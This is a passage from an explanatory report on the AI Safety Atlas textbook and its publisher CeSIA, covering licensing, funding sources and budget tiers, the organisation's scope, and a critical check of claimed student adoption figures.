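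The website is less precise about licensing. Grey and colleagues advertise "open-source content" on the home page, and CeSIA offers organisers an "open source textbook", but neither names a licence there. The title pages of the two papers don't name one either. arXiv asks authors to choose a licence for each paper and displays it on the abstract page, and some of the options allow much less than the MIT License. A teacher who wants to translate or adapt Risks should therefore check the terms of the edition they are copying, or ask CeSIA.

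The Risks paper reproduces diagrams from RAND and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it ends with a cartoon from the web comic xkcd, whose creator allows free reuse only for non-commercial purposes. The Atlas team can't give others the right to sell these images, whatever licence it chooses for its own text.

### Whether the book should become a wiki

Kidd thought the project would work best as an online resource that its authors kept updating, and wondered whether it should become a wiki after a first version. Grey had mentioned including some articles from AI Safety Info. Kidd still wanted the authors to finish a usable book first, to attract long-term funding and give later contributors something to build on.

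A wiki would let more people update passages of the Atlas that go out of date. Most wiki software also keeps every past version with a permanent link and a record of who changed what, so readers could cite exactly the text they had read.

But a wiki with many contributors could easily bring back the mixed vocabularies that the authors wanted to replace, and someone would still have to check the edits. If the team gave each export a version number and kept the old ones online, it could get much of the benefit of a wiki without letting everyone edit the book.

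## Who pays for the Atlas and what it does for CeSIA

Kidd suggested the wiki in a comment explaining a decision to fund the book. By then, the authors had worked on it unpaid for seven or eight months. Kidd runs MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, and is also a regrantor on Manifund, someone who receives a budget from a funder and chooses which projects to spend it on. The 2024 grant was $39,000, according to the donation list on Kidd's profile. Other donors added $2,070, so Kidd supplied about 95% of the $41,070 total, all of which Segerie withdrew.

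### Kidd's reasons and doubts

Grey could not start full-time work without six months of confirmed funding, and Kidd wanted that work to begin immediately. In the comment on Manifund, Kidd argued that AI safety research should grow 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years and that student groups should drive much of this growth. Many of these groups are at universities with no AI safety course, so they need a curriculum they can use without changes. Kidd thought BlueDot's courses were great but saw no reason for BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety to be the only providers.

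Kidd also considered the size of the budget, which had grown fivefold in a year. The $39,000 grant was the same share of the new budget as $7,800 would have been of the old one, and Kidd thought the book was probably good enough to have received $7,800 the year before. With the smaller budget, Kidd might well have turned down a request for the full $39,000.

Kidd did not know Grey or Corruble well, and relied partly on a recommendation of Grey from Segerie, Grey's co-author. He expected that the book would eventually need long-term funding and a permanent home. He gave only enough to reach the project's minimum, because he had other uses for the money and thought the authors could probably find more donors. If they failed, an established course provider such as BlueDot could still use what they had written.

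Kidd declared no conflict of interest. The authors had suggested their interpretability chapter as preparatory reading for MATS and other programmes, so MATS, Kidd's organisation, stood to gain a little from the book, but no more than many others.

### Open Philanthropy's part

Kidd thought it "relatively unlikely" that the book would get funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, or from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy did fund it. In the 2025 Manifund application, the team says Kidd and Open Philanthropy together paid for the first six months, but not how much Open Philanthropy gave.

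Other accounts credit the funders differently. In its launch post, CeSIA names Kidd as the textbook's main funder and does not mention Open Philanthropy. On the Atlas website, Grey and colleagues credit only Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy may have given little at first and more later, or the website may omit Kidd.

### The 2025 request

The first funding had ended by early 2025, and the team asked for one of four amounts. The table shows what each amount would have paid for. Each tier includes the work in the tiers above it.

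| Request | Period | Chapters | Videos | Teaching and translation | Sum of listed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €47,000 | 6 months | improve four | at least one pilot | none | €46,300 |
| €94,000 | 12 months | improve all nine, add one on cooperative AI | four or more | better discussion guides | €94,000 |
| €134,000 | 12 months | add one on cybersecurity | six to eight, professionally edited | Chinese translation, one round of courses with paid facilitators | €134,500, or €147,900 with buffer |
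| €183,000 | 12 months | add one on agent foundations | nine or more | more languages, three rounds of courses, printing | €165,000, or €182,800 with buffer |

The lowest tier would have kept one person working on the Strategies, Specification, Generalization and Interpretability chapters. The second would have paid for a full year, but the team would still have depended on volunteers for translation, audio and running courses. From the third tier upwards, the team could have hired contractors, including software developers, to give the main author more time to write.

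The third tier's budget items add up to more than its stated €134,000. Recurring costs of €102,100 and contractors at €32,400 already use up that amount, and the safety buffer of €13,400 brings the total to about €148,000. A donor who chose this tier would have paid for the planned work but left no reserve for overruns. The fourth tier's €183,000 does include its buffer. With both buffers counted, going from the third tier to the fourth would have cost about €35,000, which is less than the €49,000 difference between the stated amounts.

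The budget for running courses has a similar problem. The team budgeted €12,000 for a cohort with five facilitators, each working five hours a week for ten weeks at €25 an hour. The facilitators' pay comes to €6,250. The remainder may cover preparation or administration, but the team didn't list any such cost.

The pay for the main post looks modest compared with similar jobs. The team collected salaries at organisations such as BlueDot and Epoch AI and took off 25% for location, which gave a range of €55,500 to €109,500. It put the salary for the post at about €60,000 in the cheapest plan and €80,000 in the most expensive. The team chose to run the Atlas as a non-profit academic project with no income of its own, so every round of updates needs new grants.

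### What the request raised and who pays now

The request had probably raised nothing through Manifund by mid-2025. CeSIA's account then listed the Atlas as a project but showed no donations to it. The only transactions were a $10 deposit and three $1 tips, which account for the $7 balance. None of Kidd's later donations is labelled as being for the Atlas either. A foundation could still have paid CeSIA directly, or donors could have given later.

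The website credit is therefore the best clue to who paid for the work after the first grant, but it gives neither an amount nor a period. CeSIA could also have spent general funds on the Atlas, since some of the grants from its main donors were unrestricted. At the time of the launch, those donors were Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a recently established Swedish foundation. It is unclear who is paying for the book in late 2026.

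### How the book fits into CeSIA's budget

CeSIA had separately raised money for itself. In a 2024 proposal on Manifund, it described itself as a centre that EffiSciences had established in May 2024, two months after the founding date in the launch post. CeSIA remained legally part of EffiSciences until it could register as a separate non-profit. Nathan Metzger, who wanted to donate, complained that the proposal had a high minimum, a short deadline and little publicity. Florent Berthet, who ran EffiSciences and was CeSIA's head of operations, replied that Metzger could give to EffiSciences and earmark the money for CeSIA.

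The proposed budget for the first 12 months was $338,000, of which CeSIA had already raised $150,000. It allotted $212,000 to salaries, $74,000 to programmes and $52,000 to general expenses. CeSIA counted the textbook among its educational activities, but the budget had no line for it and the staff list had no post for its main author. Segerie's salary as executive director and Corruble's as part-time scientific director may have covered some of their work on the book. The rest of the work apparently depended on Kidd's grant.

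The book also helped CeSIA raise money for other work. In the 2024 proposal, CeSIA cited the groups already using the textbook as part of its track record. It did the same in late 2025 in *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a request for at least $150,000 to pursue international agreements on AI.

### Whether CeSIA was attempting too much

Commenting on the 2024 proposal, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked why such a small, new organisation was taking on advocacy, technical research and field-building at once, and how worried it was about spreading itself too thin. The textbook is part of the field-building work, which means bringing people into a field and training them.

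Berthet agreed that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work, but preferred to try several approaches first and see which had the most effect. More than 15 volunteers helped the small staff, and the activities supported each other. For example, technical projects brought contacts with public institutions, and field-building brought in volunteers. After two years at EffiSciences, the team also knew how much time field-building took. The main technical project needed only a few people, and public outreach had about half a staff post and three or four volunteers.

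This is a reasonable case for starting broadly, but Berthet set no date or measure for deciding what to drop. In its launch post some months later, CeSIA again said only that it might narrow its focus. The Atlas team faced the same problem on a smaller scale, with one full-time member and many planned formats.

### From four areas of work to three policy tracks

The launch post divides CeSIA's activities into academic field-building, AI governance, technical research and public outreach. In the 2026 CV, Segerie describes a team of seven working on three tracks. The French track covers national AI policy and influence on the G7, the European track covers the EU's AI Act, and the international track covers binding agreements on AI red lines, limits that no AI system or developer should cross.

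The two descriptions don't show that CeSIA has given up education for policy, because they categorize its work differently. The launch post sorts the work by type of activity, while the CV sorts it by where CeSIA seeks influence. Segerie also wrote the CV to present himself as a policy leader, and it lists the Atlas, the Turing Seminar and ML4Good as current work. The team sizes aren't directly comparable either, because the launch post counts eight employees and three freelancers, while Segerie doesn't say whom the seven include.

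CeSIA's fundraising and hiring show where it wanted to expand. Its late 2025 funding request was for diplomacy. In spring 2026, it advertised in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* for a head of policy analysis, a head of communications and an operations associate. None of these posts is for the textbook, but CeSIA may already have had the staff it needed for the Atlas, so the advertisement is weak evidence of how much time the book gets.

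### How the courses and the book support each other

The Atlas's first readers came from the Turing Seminar and ML4Good, and their questions guided its revisions. The semester-long seminar has seven two-hour sessions and a project, and about 100 master's students take it each year. ML4Good's bootcamps are much shorter, so they gave the authors feedback sooner.

In return, the book and its facilitation guides make it easier for other people to teach the same material. This matters more as the teaching spreads beyond Segerie, who remains the seminar's head teacher but can't teach at every bootcamp. By the time of its launch post, CeSIA was moving ML4Good into a separate organisation with Nia Gardner as executive director. It planned to increase the bootcamps to ten a year, some with money from the EU's Erasmus+ programme.

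Berthet's reply suggests that CeSIA gains future staff and volunteers from this arrangement. In the 2024 proposal, CeSIA reported that two years of field-building in France had reached over 1,000 students and guided more than 30 people towards careers in AI safety. Those figures cover all of that work and are not a count of the textbook's readers.

### A risk mapping on the OECD's website

The Atlas has also contributed to a reference tool for policymakers. *AI safety solutions mapping*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a project called GRASP at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. The project's researchers sort AI risks into eight areas, from discrimination to loss of control, and match each risk with tools and methods for reducing it. They build on the Atlas and the MIT AI Risk Repository.

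CeSIA supervises the technical work on GRASP, designs its classification of risks and solutions, and automates parts of its literature review. Because CeSIA publishes the Atlas and helped build the mapping, the mapping's use of the Atlas is not an independent endorsement. The OECD hosts the post but attaches a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. The project hoped to add the mapping to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which would be stronger recognition than a blog post.

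### The first 400 students

In the 2025 application, the team said that more than 400 students had adopted its materials "in just six months". The figures for the separate programmes add up to between 460 and 480, but at least two of them, for ML4Good and ENS, are annual. ML4Good's bootcamps reach 250 people a year and would not normally reach all of them in six months.

Even the figure of 250 ML4Good participants a year may have been a forecast. It works out to a plausible 25 per bootcamp at the planned rate of ten bootcamps a year, but ML4Good had not yet reached that rate. According to the launch post, it had run a little over ten bootcamps in total since 2022. In late 2025 CeSIA gave a figure that appears to be 200 people a year.

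Roughly three quarters of the students, 350 in all, came from ML4Good, which Segerie had founded, and the ENS seminar, which he had taught. The book had grown out of that seminar, so its organisers already knew of it. The team still described the adoption as "largely organic", on the grounds that it had spent nothing on marketing and that course organisers were choosing the book on merit.

The next largest group, about 80 students, also had a connection to CeSIA. They came from AI Safety Collab, which CeSIA lists jointly with the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). Jonathan Claybrough of ENAIS sat on CeSIA's board and is thanked on the Atlas website. The team could have mentioned this connection when it cited ENAIS's good opinion of CeSIA in the application, though it does not mean that Claybrough chose the book for the course.

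That leaves 30 to 50 students at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver as the clearest case of adoption by outsiders. UBC's organisers used the book for a second course, which suggests that they were satisfied with it. There were also smaller cases, such as a group in Moscow that the authors had not known about, whose course facilitator wrote in 2024 to thank them for the text. "Organic" fairly describes these groups, but not most of the 400.

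### Later growth and the figure of 1,000

CeSIA later raised the number of students "directly reached" to more than 1,000 on its *Impact* page. The table compares the parts of both totals.

| Programme | 2025 application | *Impact* page |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 250 | 250 |
| ENS | about 100 | about 100 |
| AI Safety Collab | about 80 | more than 300 |
| UBC | 30–50 | 30–50 |
| Sum of the parts | 460–480 | about 700 |
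| Total claimed | more than 400 | more than 1,000 |

The later parts add up to about 300 less than the total. CeSIA doesn't explain the difference. It may have added up several years for the total while giving annual figures for the parts, or included courses that had not yet started.

All the growth between the two sets of figures comes from AI Safety Collab, whose student count is uncertain. The *Impact* page gives more than 300 students for the second quarter of 2025, but CeSIA's page for course organisers describes a "record-breaking cohort" of 236 participants in more than 30 countries. If this is the same cohort, the higher figure may include people who only applied or were expected to take part. With 236 instead, the parts add up to about 630.

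Even so, the book had clearly spread beyond its makers' own courses. ML4Good and ENS made up only a little over half of the lower total, compared with three quarters earlier. CeSIA's course list includes groups in London, Hungary, Norway, India, Latin America and Gothenburg, and a Russian-speaking group. Several, including the London, Hungary and Norway groups, took part through AI Safety Collab, so they probably didn't each compare textbooks and choose this one. The Gothenburg group had tried the material before it was called the Atlas.

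The list also includes the first ML4Good bootcamp among courses that used Atlas materials. Segerie founded ML4Good in 2022, and the earliest reader comments on the text date from 2023, so the bootcamp's participants probably read something else.

CeSIA projected the largest number on the *Impact* page, 7,300 independent readers a year, from current website traffic, but it doesn't give the method. In website statistics, one person with a phone and a laptop often counts as two visitors, and someone who leaves after a minute may count as a reader. CeSIA's description of the figure also covers "students", so the figure may include some of the 1,000 people in courses.

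Segerie's claims vary more widely. In the 2026 CV, he says more than 1,000 students have used the book. In a Manifund comment posted the same year as charbel raphael, he asked another project not to reuse the Atlas's name and said thousands of students used the textbook every year. He added that career advisers at 80,000 Hours recommended it. The published course figures don't support the higher number, though it would make sense if he was counting independent readers as students.
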